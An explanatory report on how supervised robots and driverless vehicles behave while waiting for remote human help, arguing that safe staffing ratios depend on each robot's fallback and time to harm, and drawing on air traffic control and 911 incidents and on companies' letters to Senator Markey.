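# What a supervised robot does while it waits for a human, and how that sets response times and staffing

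## Why waiting matters when one person oversees many robots

In a robot operations center, people remotely help machines such as driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones, hospital carts and warehouse humanoids. The machines do most of their work alone and send a message when they meet something they cannot handle, so one person can oversee many of them. Whoever runs or licenses such a center has to decide how many robots each person may oversee and how quickly someone must respond.

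Suppose one operator is on duty and two robots ask for help at the same moment. One has parked at a curb because its software cannot tell whether a road closure ahead applies to it. The other has stopped on a rail crossing because someone is standing just beyond the rails and may step into its path. Each question will take the operator two minutes, so the two requests add the same workload. But the robot at the curb could wait an hour and only annoy a customer, while the robot on the crossing has to be off the tracks before the next train arrives.

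### Who asks and who answers

The message that each robot sent is a help request, meaning a request to an operator for a decision, information or control. "Operator" here means the remote human who answers, whatever the company calls the job. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calls them "Remote Assistance agents", and its competitor Zoox calls them "tacticians", according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American companies. The "supervised party" is whatever the operator helps, which can also be an aircraft or a person on the telephone.

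Operators help robots in different ways. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, studied operations centers for automated vehicles on behalf of MITRE, an American research organization. In the least demanding exchange they describe, the vehicle proposes a route around an obstacle and the operator approves it. In a more demanding one, the operator draws the route or tells the vehicle what the object in the road is. An operator can also start the exchange, for instance by ordering a vehicle to stop. Robots off the road also need other kinds of help. For teams of exploring robots, *FlyKites* (2025) lists identifying a target, taking over the controls, manipulating an object and resolving a temporary failure. It adds that an unbroken chain of communication must link robot and operator for as long as the help lasts.

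### Advice and driving

Remote help takes two forms, which place very different demands on the operator. If a driverless vehicle is stuck behind a double-parked van, the operator can either steer it around the van remotely or send instructions that the vehicle carries out itself. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) uses this maneuver to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. The choice changes the vehicle's level of automation under J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE. A vehicle that needs the remote driver is at Level 3, where the system drives but relies on a human to take over when asked. A vehicle that needs only the instructions is at Level 4, where it must cope without a human takeover. SAE (2021) counted the distinction among the thorniest issues in that year's revision of the standard.

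The British standards body, BSI (2023), defines a remote driver as anyone out of sight of the vehicle who steers, brakes or accelerates, and also anyone who watches the road in order to intervene at once if safety requires it. So a person who never touches a control may still be driving. A note to BSI's definition of remote assistance excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention.

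Most American companies say their remote staff give vehicles advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents answer specific requests and do not continuously watch any vehicle, and the driving system may use or reject what they send. But Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its operators can take control and drive a vehicle at low speed, and the newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use real teleoperation.

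A remote driver has to attend to one moving vehicle continuously, because a lapse of even a second or two is dangerous. An adviser can leave the machine alone between questions, so one person can serve many machines. This works only if the machine does something safe while it waits. According to AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes best practices, a driverless vehicle that meets circumstances beyond its design is meant to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, and can ask for guidance from there.

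Some people in the field conclude that slow answers are not a safety problem. Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, explains the reasoning in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. On this view, the vehicle remains fully responsible for safe operation and remote assistance only keeps it in service, so frequent calls for help may be expensive but not dangerous. A long wait would then be a customer service problem.

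The argument holds for the robot at the curb. The robot on the crossing is also, formally, waiting only for advice, but it needs that advice to get off the rails. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises a similar objection. Several companies had told the senator's staff that a vehicle that cannot reach its operator in time will often pull over by itself. The office replied in its report that this assumes the vehicle can pull over without the operator's guidance. Rudin and colleagues would have companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risk. That seems the better starting assumption, because so much depends on where a machine stops.

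### The terms, applied to the two robots

Suppose the operator's first useful instruction takes effect one minute after the operator opens a request, and finishing the request takes another minute. A train will reach the crossing three minutes after both robots ask for help. The two requests look identical on the operator's screen, and the operator happens to open the one from the robot at the curb.

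| Term | Meaning | Robot at the curb | Robot on the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | What the robot does between asking for help and receiving it, or if help never comes | Stays parked | Stays on the rails |
| Queue wait | Time from the help request until an operator opens it | None | 2 minutes |
| Handling time | How long the request occupies the operator | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Response time | Time from the help request until the operator's first useful instruction takes effect | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
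| Time to harm | How long the fallback can last before it causes injury, damage or an unacceptable obstruction | Hours | 3 minutes |

The robot on the crossing begins to move as the train arrives. If the operator had opened its request first, it would have received its instruction after one minute and had two minutes to roll clear. The robot at the curb would have waited three minutes, and nobody would have been harmed.

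Occupancy is the share of an operator's working time spent handling requests. If nothing else happens that hour, the operator is busy for four minutes out of sixty, an occupancy of about 7 percent, regardless of the order in which the operator handles the requests. The staffing ratio is the number of robots in service per operator on duty, here two to one. Both figures look comfortable, but they are the same in the version with the collision.

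Response time includes much more than latency, the delay on the network. Waymo reports a latency of a fraction of a second. In the example, the robot on the crossing waits three minutes, nearly all of it while the operator attends to another robot or works out what the cameras show. Companies have good reason to keep latency low, but halving it would barely shorten that wait.

Response time is also measured only from when the robot asks for help. If a confused robot rolls onto the rails and sends its request a minute later, the center's records omit that minute. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman explains that a vehicle that asks more often than necessary needs more staff and may delay trips, while one that fails to ask may do something dangerous. He warns that counting requests works against safety if it pressures engineers to reduce them.

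Time to harm depends on both the robot and where it is. The same machine, running the same software and stopping whenever it is in doubt, has hours at the curb but minutes on the rails. Time to harm differs from neglect time, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure by the decline in a robot's performance when nobody attends to it. Both robots in the example have stopped making progress, but only the one on the rails is in danger.

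### Two conditions for a safe ratio

The claim examined here is that a staffing ratio is safe only if it meets both a workload condition and a waiting condition. Operators must not have more work than they can do well, and no robot may wait for help longer than its fallback stays safe.

A center can meet the workload condition but fail the waiting condition, as in the example of the operator with 7 percent occupancy. The reverse also happens. Suppose a fleet's robots can always find a quiet place to park and wait, but they send questions all day. The operators never get a break and begin to approve routes they have not properly checked. More staff or fewer questions would help, but a better parking maneuver would not.

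Studies of hospital robots offer some evidence that waiting for human help can cause problems even when staff are not overloaded. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated a hospital in which human transporters were busy less than half the time before any robots were added. Adding robots made late deliveries more frequent in every fleet tested, which the paper attributes to the robots' need for human support and the resulting queues. The timing of requests can make these delays worse. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) found that a dispatch rule designed to reduce lateness sent robots out disproportionately often when no transporter was free, so their requests reached people who were already busy. The harm in both papers is a late delivery, but the same queues would also delay help for robots that cannot wait as safely.

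The waiting condition is also harder to check than the workload condition, because it applies to each wait individually. Response times can average one minute even if a few waits last ten, and one of those may happen at a crossing. Requests also bunch together, because a storm or a power cut can stop many robots within the same minute. No center can promise that a long wait will never occur, so somebody has to decide how rare long waits must be, and that decision again depends on what the robot would be doing while it waits.

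Sorting the queue by urgency solves the problem of the two robots above, but not that of two robots waiting on two different crossings. With a single operator, one robot has to wait for at least part of the time the operator spends handling the other, and only another operator or a different fallback can change that. How often this happens depends on the number of robots, how often they request help, and how often their fallback leaves them somewhere dangerous.

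### What a bare ratio leaves out

The number of robots per operator doesn't show whether staffing is adequate unless we also know how often the robots request help and where they wait for it. Suppose a company announces one operator for every thirty robots. That ratio may be far too cautious if each robot requests help once a day and waits at a curb, but it may be reckless if each requests help several times an hour and waits in a traffic lane.

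The missing data include how often requests arrive and how long they take to handle, and nobody can work out occupancy without them. All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their operators intervene, so outsiders cannot check even the workload condition. Even if the companies disclosed this, a regulator could not check the waiting condition without knowing where the robots stop, how long they can stay there, and how the longest response times compare with that limit.

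Rudin and colleagues reject the idea of one correct ratio for every center and describe two ways to find a suitable one. A center can measure the operator's mental, visual and other kinds of load and reduce the number of vehicles until overload becomes acceptably rare. This addresses the workload condition but may miss the robot on the crossing. Alternatively, a center can judge the whole system by its results, raising the number of vehicles per operator until failures appear and settling near that threshold. The American aviation regulator does something comparable with commercial drones, requiring the company to propose a ratio and demonstrate that nothing fails across the full range of operation. Judging by results can capture both conditions, provided that the trials include simultaneous requests from badly placed robots and count an overlong wait as a failure even if there is no collision.

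### Why air traffic control and 911 centers serve as models

Robot operations centers are new, and the senator's report found no federal standards for how American companies should run remote assistance. It is natural to borrow from air traffic control and 911 call centers, which have decades of experience in training people, planning shifts and deciding how many staff a given amount of traffic requires.

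Air traffic control and 911 call taking also each resemble a way of dividing work that Rudin and colleagues observe in vehicle centers. An air traffic controller, like an operator with an assigned group of vehicles, looks after a known set of aircraft and gives instructions without touching the controls. Changing Lanes makes this comparison for Waymo, whose staff help with ambiguous situations but do not steer. 911 calls arrive unpredictably, and the next free call taker answers and has to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds. An operator who takes robot requests from a shared queue works the same way. The queue lets fewer people serve a larger fleet, but each vehicle gets less active oversight.

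The comparisons are loose, and companies reject some of them. Waymo objects to comparing its agents with aircraft dispatchers, the airline staff who follow a flight from the ground, saying that dispatchers monitor an entire journey and its agents do not.

For staffing, a more important difference is that pilots keep flying the aircraft while a controller is busy, and a 911 caller can often begin first aid while waiting. The number of people that one controller or call taker can safely serve already reflects what those people do for themselves. A driverless vehicle, as Rudin and colleagues point out, has no trained person on board to take over, and until the operator answers it has only the fallback that its engineers gave it.

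## What airline crews and 911 callers do when nobody answers

Before borrowing a staffing figure from air traffic control or a 911 center, a planner needs to know what a flight crew or caller could do if nobody answered. The crew's options depend on flight rules, fuel and onboard equipment, while the caller's depend on the emergency and who else is there.

### What pilots do when the radio goes silent

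Airliners normally fly under instrument flight rules, under which controllers assign each one a route and altitude and keep other traffic away from it. If the radio fails, the pilots follow a standing plan set out in *§ 91.185 IFR operations* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Pilots who can see well enough to fly visually do so and land as soon as practicable. Pilots in cloud have to work out their route, altitude and when to descend.

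Crews that lose radio contact fly the last route a controller assigned. If the controller was steering them by compass headings when the radio failed, they fly straight to the point those headings were leading to. If they have no assigned route, they fly the one the controller told them to expect, or, if there was none, the one in their flight plan.

The pilots fly at the highest of three altitudes: the one last assigned, the minimum for that stretch of the route, and the one they were told to expect later. For example, if a controller has assigned 6,000 feet and told them to expect 9,000 feet later, and hills make the minimum 7,000 feet, they fly at 9,000 feet.

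The timing of the descent depends on what the controller said before the radio failed. Controllers who cannot yet accept an arriving airplane have it fly a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped loop, and give the pilots a time to expect further clearance. If the radio then fails, the pilots leave the loop at that time. If they weren't given a time, they plan their descent around the arrival time calculated from the flight plan.

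According to *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, a section of the Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, controllers assume that the pilots of a silent airplane are following this rule, so they can predict where it will go and move other traffic out of its way. The pilots decide whether the failure is an emergency. If it is, they may depart from the flight rules as far as the situation requires.

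The rule works best when one airplane has lost its radio but controllers can still see it and talk to everyone else. It helps less when the controllers themselves go silent, because then nobody on the ground is directing the other traffic.

### How long an airplane can wait

An airplane can follow such a plan only while it has fuel. Under eCFR's *§ 121.639 Fuel supply*, a domestic airline flight may not take off without enough fuel to reach its destination, then the most distant alternate airport if the rules require one, and then fly for another 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption. eCFR lists different requirements for international and charter flights, including enough fuel to circle for 30 minutes at 1,500 feet above the alternate and, for certain jets without an alternate, enough to cruise for two hours after reaching the destination.

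These fuel amounts apply at takeoff. Headwinds, detours and earlier holding all use fuel, so a crew that reaches an airport where nobody answers may have much less time than the regulations provide for. But the crew can read the fuel gauge and knows roughly when it must leave for another airport, which makes an airliner's time to harm unusually easy to calculate. The operator of a robot that has stopped in an unusual place often has no comparable way to tell how much time is left.

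### The last half minute before a collision

Fuel doesn't help when another aircraft is on a converging path, so airliners carry TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that works without any input from the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, typically once a second at close range, and estimates the time left until the closest approach. According to an FAA booklet, that time in seconds is the distance in nautical miles divided by the closing speed in knots, times 3,600. Two aircraft that are five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. TCAS makes a similar calculation for altitude and alerts the pilots only when both results fall below a threshold.

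The first alert, a traffic advisory, helps the pilots find the other aircraft. According to slides that the FAA presented in 2024, they should not maneuver in response to it. The second, a resolution advisory, gives them a vertical speed or pitch to fly or avoid. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate so that, for example, one climbs while the other descends. The thresholds vary with height:

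| Height of the airplane | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above the ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

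Aircraft that drift together slowly could get very close before the time ran low, so the system also alerts at fixed distances.

A human on the ground would struggle to do this job. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), by Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, cites a study of expert tower controllers whose average times to detect an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. Most of that range is longer than the warning in the right-hand column. More controllers would help only up to a point, because even someone watching a single airplane needs time to notice that something is wrong. Protection against hazards that develop this fast therefore has to be on board.

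### The night nobody answered at Washington National

Shortly after midnight on March 23, 2011, the only controller in the tower at Washington National Airport fell asleep. RecallCheck's *Aviation Event #5753* reproduces the NTSB's almost minute-by-minute narrative of the incident.

At 12:04 the regional approach controller, who handles arrivals before the tower takes over, told the pilots of American Airlines flight 1012 to call the tower. A minute later they reported that nobody had replied. They called again, tried the emergency frequency, and then broke off their approach and climbed away. The approach controller and his supervisor telephoned the tower but could not reach it either. The pilots said they had a little fuel to spare and would rather wait than divert at once.

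The approach controller then recalled an earlier incident in which a controller had locked himself out of the same tower and crews had landed as they would at an airport without a tower. The American pilots decided to do the same and announced their position on the tower frequency as they came in. At 12:18 they reported that they had landed. United Airlines flight 628 followed and was clear of the runway at 12:26. The tower answered at 12:28, about 23 minutes after American's first unanswered call.

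During those 23 minutes, the crew could circle, land without the tower, or fly to another airport. The approach supervisor said afterwards that he might have held the flight instead of letting it land, and that it would then probably have diverted within ten minutes. So the tower was silent for longer than the crew could comfortably have circled, but they had other good choices.

The pilots also had help from the approach controller, who could see them on radar for most of the approach, passed on what he knew, and tuned a spare radio to the tower's frequency to listen in. A robot whose operator doesn't answer can get similar help only if someone else at the center notices and has the tools to help.

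The controller was silent because he had fallen asleep, not because he had too much work. He was on his fourth midnight shift of the week and had barely slept that day. He described his workload as light to moderate, so any staffing calculation based on occupancy would have found one controller sufficient. Afterwards the FAA put a second person on the night shift and had the tower and the approach facility check contact with each other every half hour.

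### Ninety seconds without radar at Newark

On April 28, 2025, controllers in Philadelphia were guiding airplanes toward Newark when the data line carrying their radar picture failed. The failure affected every flight the group was handling. Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025) reports that an FAA official told a Senate panel the backup line did not take over as designed.

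In *Inside the multi-day meltdown at Newark airport*, Muntean, Marsh and colleagues quote a source who said radar was out for at least 90 seconds and radio for a minute, while the transportation secretary said the outage lasted 30 seconds. The facility was controlling about 15 to 20 flights, none of which crashed. The pilots of one United flight called five times before they got an answer. A controller told another United crew that the radar was gone and that they should stay on their arrival route at 6,000 feet.

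The radar failed again for 90 seconds on May 9. According to WHYY's *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport* (2025), pilots who lose contact continue on the path they were last given, then start broadcasting their position to other aircraft in the area if the silence goes on. At 250 knots, an airplane covers more than six nautical miles in 90 seconds.

The last path controllers had assigned was safe largely because they had built in a safety margin before losing contact. Jordan Morales, a former controller, explains in Journal-News' *Controllers briefly lost contact with Newark planes before wider flight disruptions* that controllers do not put aircraft on paths where they could collide if one pilot is slow to respond. In a total outage, the facility would also call a neighboring one to take over.

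When the line failed a third time, on May 11, the backup worked, but officials still stopped all Newark traffic for about 45 minutes as a precaution, according to WHYY's *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online* (2025). At least five FAA employees had taken 45 days of trauma leave after the first outage, so the facility also had fewer people, and the FAA limited the number of flights.

These cases are limited evidence that the fallback is safe. Two airliners landed safely in clear weather on a quiet night, and about 20 flights came through a brief outage. Even if those 20 flights had been independent trials, which they were not, 20 successes in a row would be compatible with an accident rate of up to about 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The cases show how the fallback works in practice, but the reasons to trust it are its design and the long experience of airports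 without towers.

### Where the protection ends

#### On the runway

An airplane in the air can keep moving along a safe path, but there is no safe path for two airplanes on one runway. In 2011 the approach controller sent the United flight in because he believed the American flight had left the runway. He had not asked the American crew to report clear. He later told investigators he had assumed they were clear because crews are supposed to leave the runway and because he had heard the pilots talking to maintenance staff about their gate. His radar had lost their airplane just before it touched down.

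He was right, but nothing in the fallback had guaranteed it. An airport vehicle had also been calling the tower that night without getting an answer, and maintenance work on the airfield was due to start at one o'clock, about half an hour after the controller woke. Both airlines had federal approval to land at certain airports without a working tower, but neither approval listed Washington National. Whether the landings broke the airlines' operating rules is disputed, and FlightGlobal reported that at least one of the airlines denied it. Runways are risky even when the controller is awake. The NTSB also investigated a runway incursion at the same airport in May 2024, in which an airliner and a small business aircraft came too close but nobody was hurt.

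#### When pilots separate themselves by eye

Controllers can hand part of their work to a pilot by approving "visual separation", in which the pilot agrees to see the other aircraft and stay clear of it. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter whose crew was using visual separation collided with an airliner near Washington National, and all 67 people aboard both aircraft died (NTSB, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, 2026).

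The tower controller was on duty and answering, but he was working two positions, one for airplanes and one for helicopters. In the 20 minutes before the collision he handled between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time, and he told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" when he had ten. About two minutes before the collision, he warned the helicopter crew about the airliner. They said they could see it and asked for visual separation, which he approved. He then turned to other aircraft. About 20 seconds before the collision, just after an automatic conflict alert, he asked the crew again whether they had the airliner in sight and told them to pass behind it. A radio transmission from the helicopter blocked part of that instruction.

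The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, far below the height at which TCAS starts to issue resolution advisories, so the system could at most have pointed out the traffic. The last automatic protection was therefore missing where aircraft fly closest together, and safety depended on the helicopter crew identifying the right lights in the dark. The NTSB found that the probable cause was partly the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and partly the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation.

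Homendy reported that enough staff were in the building at the time of the accident to split the two positions, and that keeping them combined had increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance. If they had been split, one controller would have had seven airplanes and another five helicopters. Twelve aircraft looked manageable for one person only because some of the crews had taken over part of the job. A staffing ratio that depends on crews' help becomes unsafe when that help fails, even if the number of aircraft per controller stays the same.

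#### When the fuel runs down

The FAA's response at Newark shows how briefly an airliner can wait in the air. At one point, arriving flights faced average delays of about four hours, more than five times the 45-minute fuel reserve, so no crew could have spent the delay circling. The FAA instead imposed a ground delay, which held airplanes at their departure airports, where waiting takes time and costs money but doesn't use the fuel reserve. An airplane can wait for hours at a gate but for perhaps ten minutes over a closed airport, just as a robot can wait longer at a curb than on a rail crossing.

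### What callers can do for themselves

People who call 911 also differ widely in what they can do while they wait. Someone who smells smoke can leave the building, and someone with a badly cut arm can press on the wound. The best measurements come from cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and brain damage begins within minutes. A bystander who starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mainly by pushing hard on the chest, keeps some blood moving until a defibrillator can restart a normal rhythm.

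In *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (1993), Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues fitted a formula to records of 1,667 patients in King County, Washington. The formula starts from a 67 percent chance of survival at the moment of collapse and subtracts 2.3 percentage points for each minute until CPR begins, 1.1 points for each minute until defibrillation, and 2.1 points for each minute until advanced care such as drugs and a breathing tube.

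Suppose an ambulance crew arrives after eight minutes and supplies all the care still missing. If nobody has done CPR, all three losses run for eight minutes, and predicted survival is 23 percent. If a bystander began CPR after one minute, predicted survival is about 39 percent, because it falls by 3.2 points per minute once CPR has begun, instead of 5.5. The American Heart Association has long quoted steeper falls of 7 to 10 percent per minute without CPR and 3 to 4 percent with it. Both sets of figures mainly describe the patients with the best prospects, whose collapse somebody saw and whose heart rhythm a shock could correct, so they should not be applied to every cardiac arrest.

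A much larger Swedish study, *Early Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Hasselqvist-Ax et al., 2015), supports the same conclusion. It compared 30,381 witnessed arrests. Of the patients who received CPR before the ambulance came, 10.5 percent were alive after 30 days, compared with 4.0 percent of the others. The two groups also differed in other ways, because bystanders did not choose at random whom to help. After statistical adjustment, the odds of survival were still about twice as high with early CPR.

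CPR delays harm, but someone still has to answer the call. Many callers do not know how to do CPR, and call takers often coach them through the compressions by telephone. An untrained caller therefore has a useful fallback only after somebody picks up, which is a good reason to be wary of assuming that every caller can do CPR while waiting.

### Driving to the hospital instead of waiting

A bystander's best response to a gunshot or stab wound may be to drive the victim to a trauma center. Wandling, Nathens and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Prehospital Mode of Transport With Mortality in Penetrating Trauma*, examined the records of 103,029 patients at 298 trauma centers in large American cities. About 2.2 percent of patients who arrived by private vehicle died, compared with 11.6 percent of those who came by ground ambulance. After adjustment for differences such as injury severity,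 the odds of death were 62 percent lower for patients who came by private vehicle (55 percent lower for gunshot wounds and 68 percent lower for stab wounds).

These numbers almost certainly overstate the benefit of going by private car. Someone who can walk to a friend's car is in better shape than someone lying unconscious on the pavement, and hospital records capture that difference imperfectly. Before adjustment, the odds of death were about 83 percent lower for people who came by private car, so the differences the researchers could measure explained a good part of the gap. Differences they could not measure may explain more. The data also leave out people who died without reaching a hospital.

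Philadelphia offers a fairer comparison, because police officers there regularly drive shooting and stabbing victims to the hospital, even when they are very badly hurt. In *Severity-Adjusted Mortality in Trauma Patients Transported by Police*, Band, Salhi and colleagues (2014) studied 4,122 patients, 1,161 of whom came by police car. Before adjustment, 29.8 percent of police-transported patients died, compared with 26.5 percent of ambulance patients. After adjustment for injury severity, the police-transported patients had 22 percent lower odds of death, but the uncertainty range just included no difference.

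The two studies suggest that in a city with a trauma center nearby, going at once by car is probably no worse than waiting for an ambulance, and may be better. Both compare ways of travelling, and neither measured how long anyone waited for a call taker. Their narrower relevance to staffing is that some callers can leave the queue and still get help, which makes the service's long waits less deadly than they would otherwise be.

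### Callers who have no fallback

All of this requires someone present who can act. If a person's heart stops while they are alone, nobody gives CPR or calls 911. Someone trapped under a car or in an upstairs bedroom can talk but cannot leave. A four-year-old may be able to call about an unconscious parent but cannot do effective chest compressions or drive. The outcome for these callers depends almost entirely on how quickly help arrives.

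Averages are also misleading when some callers can cope alone for longer than others. If most of a center's callers can manage for a few minutes, a thirty-second wait looks harmless in its statistics, but the same wait lowers the chance of survival for a parent in cardiac arrest whose child is calling. A center that serves both has to staff and sort its queue with the callers who can't wait in mind, because nobody knows which callers those are until someone answers.

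### What a driverless robot lacks

An airline crew does several things for the air traffic controller that nobody does for a robot's operator. According to Rudin and colleagues, a pilot has full awareness of the aircraft, can override its automatic features and can take manual control. In an emergency, one pilot flies while the other works on the fault. A driverless vehicle's operator has to resolve the problem through the vehicle's sensor feeds or its driving system.

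Even after the wait ends, the operator has to understand the scene through the same equipment that had the problem. If a dirty camera caused the help request, the operator may be looking through that camera. An air traffic controller, by contrast, can ask a puzzled pilot what they see.

A controller who handles twelve airliners shares the work with two pilots in each, so 25 trained people are looking after twelve machines. An operator with twelve driverless robots also has twelve machines to handle, but is the only trained person for all of them. A 911 center also relies on people it doesn't employ, since nearly every call comes from someone at the scene who can describe it and often help.

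Engineers can build in some of what a robot lacks. A robot that parks itself off the road, like a caller who has walked out of a burning house, is in a better position to wait than a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane. Few robots can weigh an unusual situation, recall how others handled it and choose among three reasonable plans, as the American Airlines crew did in 2011.

### What can be borrowed anyway

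Much of the discipline of these services also applies to robot centers. About 90 seconds before the 2025 collision, the crew of an Air Force helicopter called the Washington tower while the controller was dealing with a landing. He told them to stand by and answered their call about half a minute later. The crew knew he had heard them, and he could deal with the landing first. A robot center can likewise confirm each request at once and answer the most urgent first, but it should not count the confirmation as the response.

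The expect-further-clearance time is also worth copying. The pilot and controller both know what the pilot should do if nobody calls back by then. An operator could tell a delivery robot to wait at a corner and return to base if it receives no message within ten minutes. This is useful only if returning is safe, which someone should check before giving the instruction.

Robot centers could also adopt the changes aviation officials made after pilots got no answer. After 2011 the FAA stopped relying on one person at night and introduced regular contact checks. At Newark, officials cut traffic when they doubted their equipment, without waiting for another outage. A robot center that loses half its screens could likewise hold any robots that haven't left their depots.

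After the collision, Homendy found nothing in the tower's procedures or training documents on how and when controllers should ask for relief from their workload. The controller said he would have asked to split the positions if two more helicopters had arrived. A center would do better to write such a limit down in advance, since people who are already overloaded are poorly placed to judge it.

Neither the ratio nor the wait that a service considers acceptable carries over to robots. One published estimate of how many remote drivers a fleet needs is modeled on air traffic control, and others will be tempted to do the same. In the two minutes before the 2025 collision, the controller was responsible for twelve aircraft and exchanged messages with six of them. The other six continued without hearing from him because each had a crew. A planner who uses this example to justify giving one operator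 twelve robots has to show what the six unattended robots would do during those two minutes, and whether they could keep doing it if the operator needed ten minutes.

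## What driverless vehicles do while a request is open

A driverless vehicle's fallback is a sequence of actions, and the danger can change at every step. During a single help request, a robotaxi may slow down, stop at an intersection, wait, try again and finally pull over. Working out how long it can safely wait requires a record of what it does and where it is at each moment.

### Recording a wait second by second

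The record should begin when the vehicle first changes its behavior, which may be several seconds before it asks for help, and end when it is no longer obstructing anyone. It should also show when the vehicle sends the request, when an operator opens it, when the operator sends an instruction and when the vehicle acts on it. Each entry should include the vehicle's speed, its position on the road and whether others can get past.

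The times below are invented, but the behavior follows Waymo's description of how its cars handle a traffic light that has lost power. The car treats the intersection as a four-way stop and sometimes sends an operator a request to confirm that it may proceed.

| Time | What the vehicle does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| −4 seconds | Detects the dark light and slows down | Helps another vehicle |
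| 0 | Stops at the line and asks for confirmation | Helps another vehicle |
| 40 seconds | Stays at the line while a second robotaxi stops behind it | Helps another vehicle |
| 130 seconds | Stays at the line | Opens the request |
| 138 seconds | Receives the confirmation but lets a pedestrian cross | Finishes the request |
| 146 seconds | Starts to cross | Helps another vehicle |
| 152 seconds | Clears the intersection | Helps another vehicle |

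The queue wait is 130 seconds, the handling time 8 seconds and the response time 146 seconds. A center that logged only its operators' work would record a simple question settled in 8 seconds, even though the people behind the car waited about two and a half minutes.

Some requests end without an answer because the vehicle determines what to do before a human responds. These requests belong in the record too, with the time the vehicle moved on and the reason. The second robotaxi also belongs in the record, since it may soon send a request of its own.

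### Approval, input and request

Rudin and colleagues call an exchange an "approval" when the operator confirms the vehicle's own plan, and an "input" when the operator supplies the plan. They call an exchange a "request" when the operator starts it. "Operator's order" is a clearer name, because a help request comes from the robot.

A vehicle waiting for approval has a plan, so its engineers could let it proceed cautiously if nobody answers. A vehicle waiting for input has no usable plan, so unless the scene changes, it can only stay where it is or move somewhere safer.

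When an operator needs to give a vehicle an order, the vehicle carries on as before until the order arrives, while the people who need it to do something else wait. If firefighters ask a company to keep its cars out of a street, the response time should be measured from when they ask.

Developers told Rudin and colleagues that their vehicles ask for help, receive it and act on it while fully stopped. This makes sense on a slow city street because the operator can study a scene that isn't moving past, and a vehicle that rejects the advice is no worse off than before.

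### Why a truck cannot stop to ask

A truck traveling at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet per second. If it stops in its lane to request help with an object ahead, traffic behind it approaches at the same speed. A driver who notices the stopped truck from 500 feet away has about five seconds to brake or change lanes, so the truck may cause a crash before an operator opens its request.

The truck therefore has to request help while moving, and the scene changes during the wait. Rudin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of drivers in partly automated cars, who needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over after an alert and nearly 20 seconds in the slowest case. At 65 miles per hour, a truck travels about 260 feet in the average time and 1,900 feet in the longest. Those drivers could also see the road directly, whereas a remote operator has to open the request and understand the road from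 video. Advice about which lane to take is useless once the truck has passed the object.

Rudin and colleagues suggest a "soft stop", in which the truck slows down gradually while the operator studies the problem. If no instruction comes within a safe period, the truck pulls over and sends another request from there. When the operations center is busy, the freight is delayed, but the truck isn't left standing in traffic. This requires somewhere to pull over, which a bridge or work zone may not have.

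Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, describes a similar fallback. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Markey that if an operator fails to respond for any reason, the truck would carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Interiano does not say in the letter how long the truck would wait first, or what it would do where there is no shoulder.

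If a Waymo car stops just short of the shoulder, in the adjacent lane, a specially trained operator can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle, according to Waymo's letter. Moving 60 feet at that speed takes about 20 seconds, in addition to the wait for the operator. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo has paused freeway rides in every market, so the company has little use for the tool at present.

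### What each company's vehicle does without an answer

Aurora's reply was one of seven that companies sent the senator in February and March 2026. The replies give the order of events but almost no times, so a second-by-second record of these fleets would still have many gaps.

| Company | What its letter describes if help does not come | Whether an operator can move the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck carries out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway | No |
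| May Mobility | No fallback described | No |
| Motional | The car stays stopped in a minimal risk condition, and field staff may come | Only by suggesting or approving a path |
| Nuro | The vehicle comes to a safe state if the connection fails completely | No |
| Tesla | No fallback described | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | The car keeps working on the question, and looks for a place to pull over if the connection fails | By suggesting a path, or with the 2 mph shoulder tool |
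| Zoox | The car can pull over by itself | Only by suggesting a path |

Tesla says in its letter that operators first try other remedies, such as nudging the car a short distance or rebooting its systems. If those fail, an operator may drive a car that is stationary or barely moving out of a "compromising position" to avoid waiting for a field worker or first responder. If a fleet needed this often, it would soon run short of operators.

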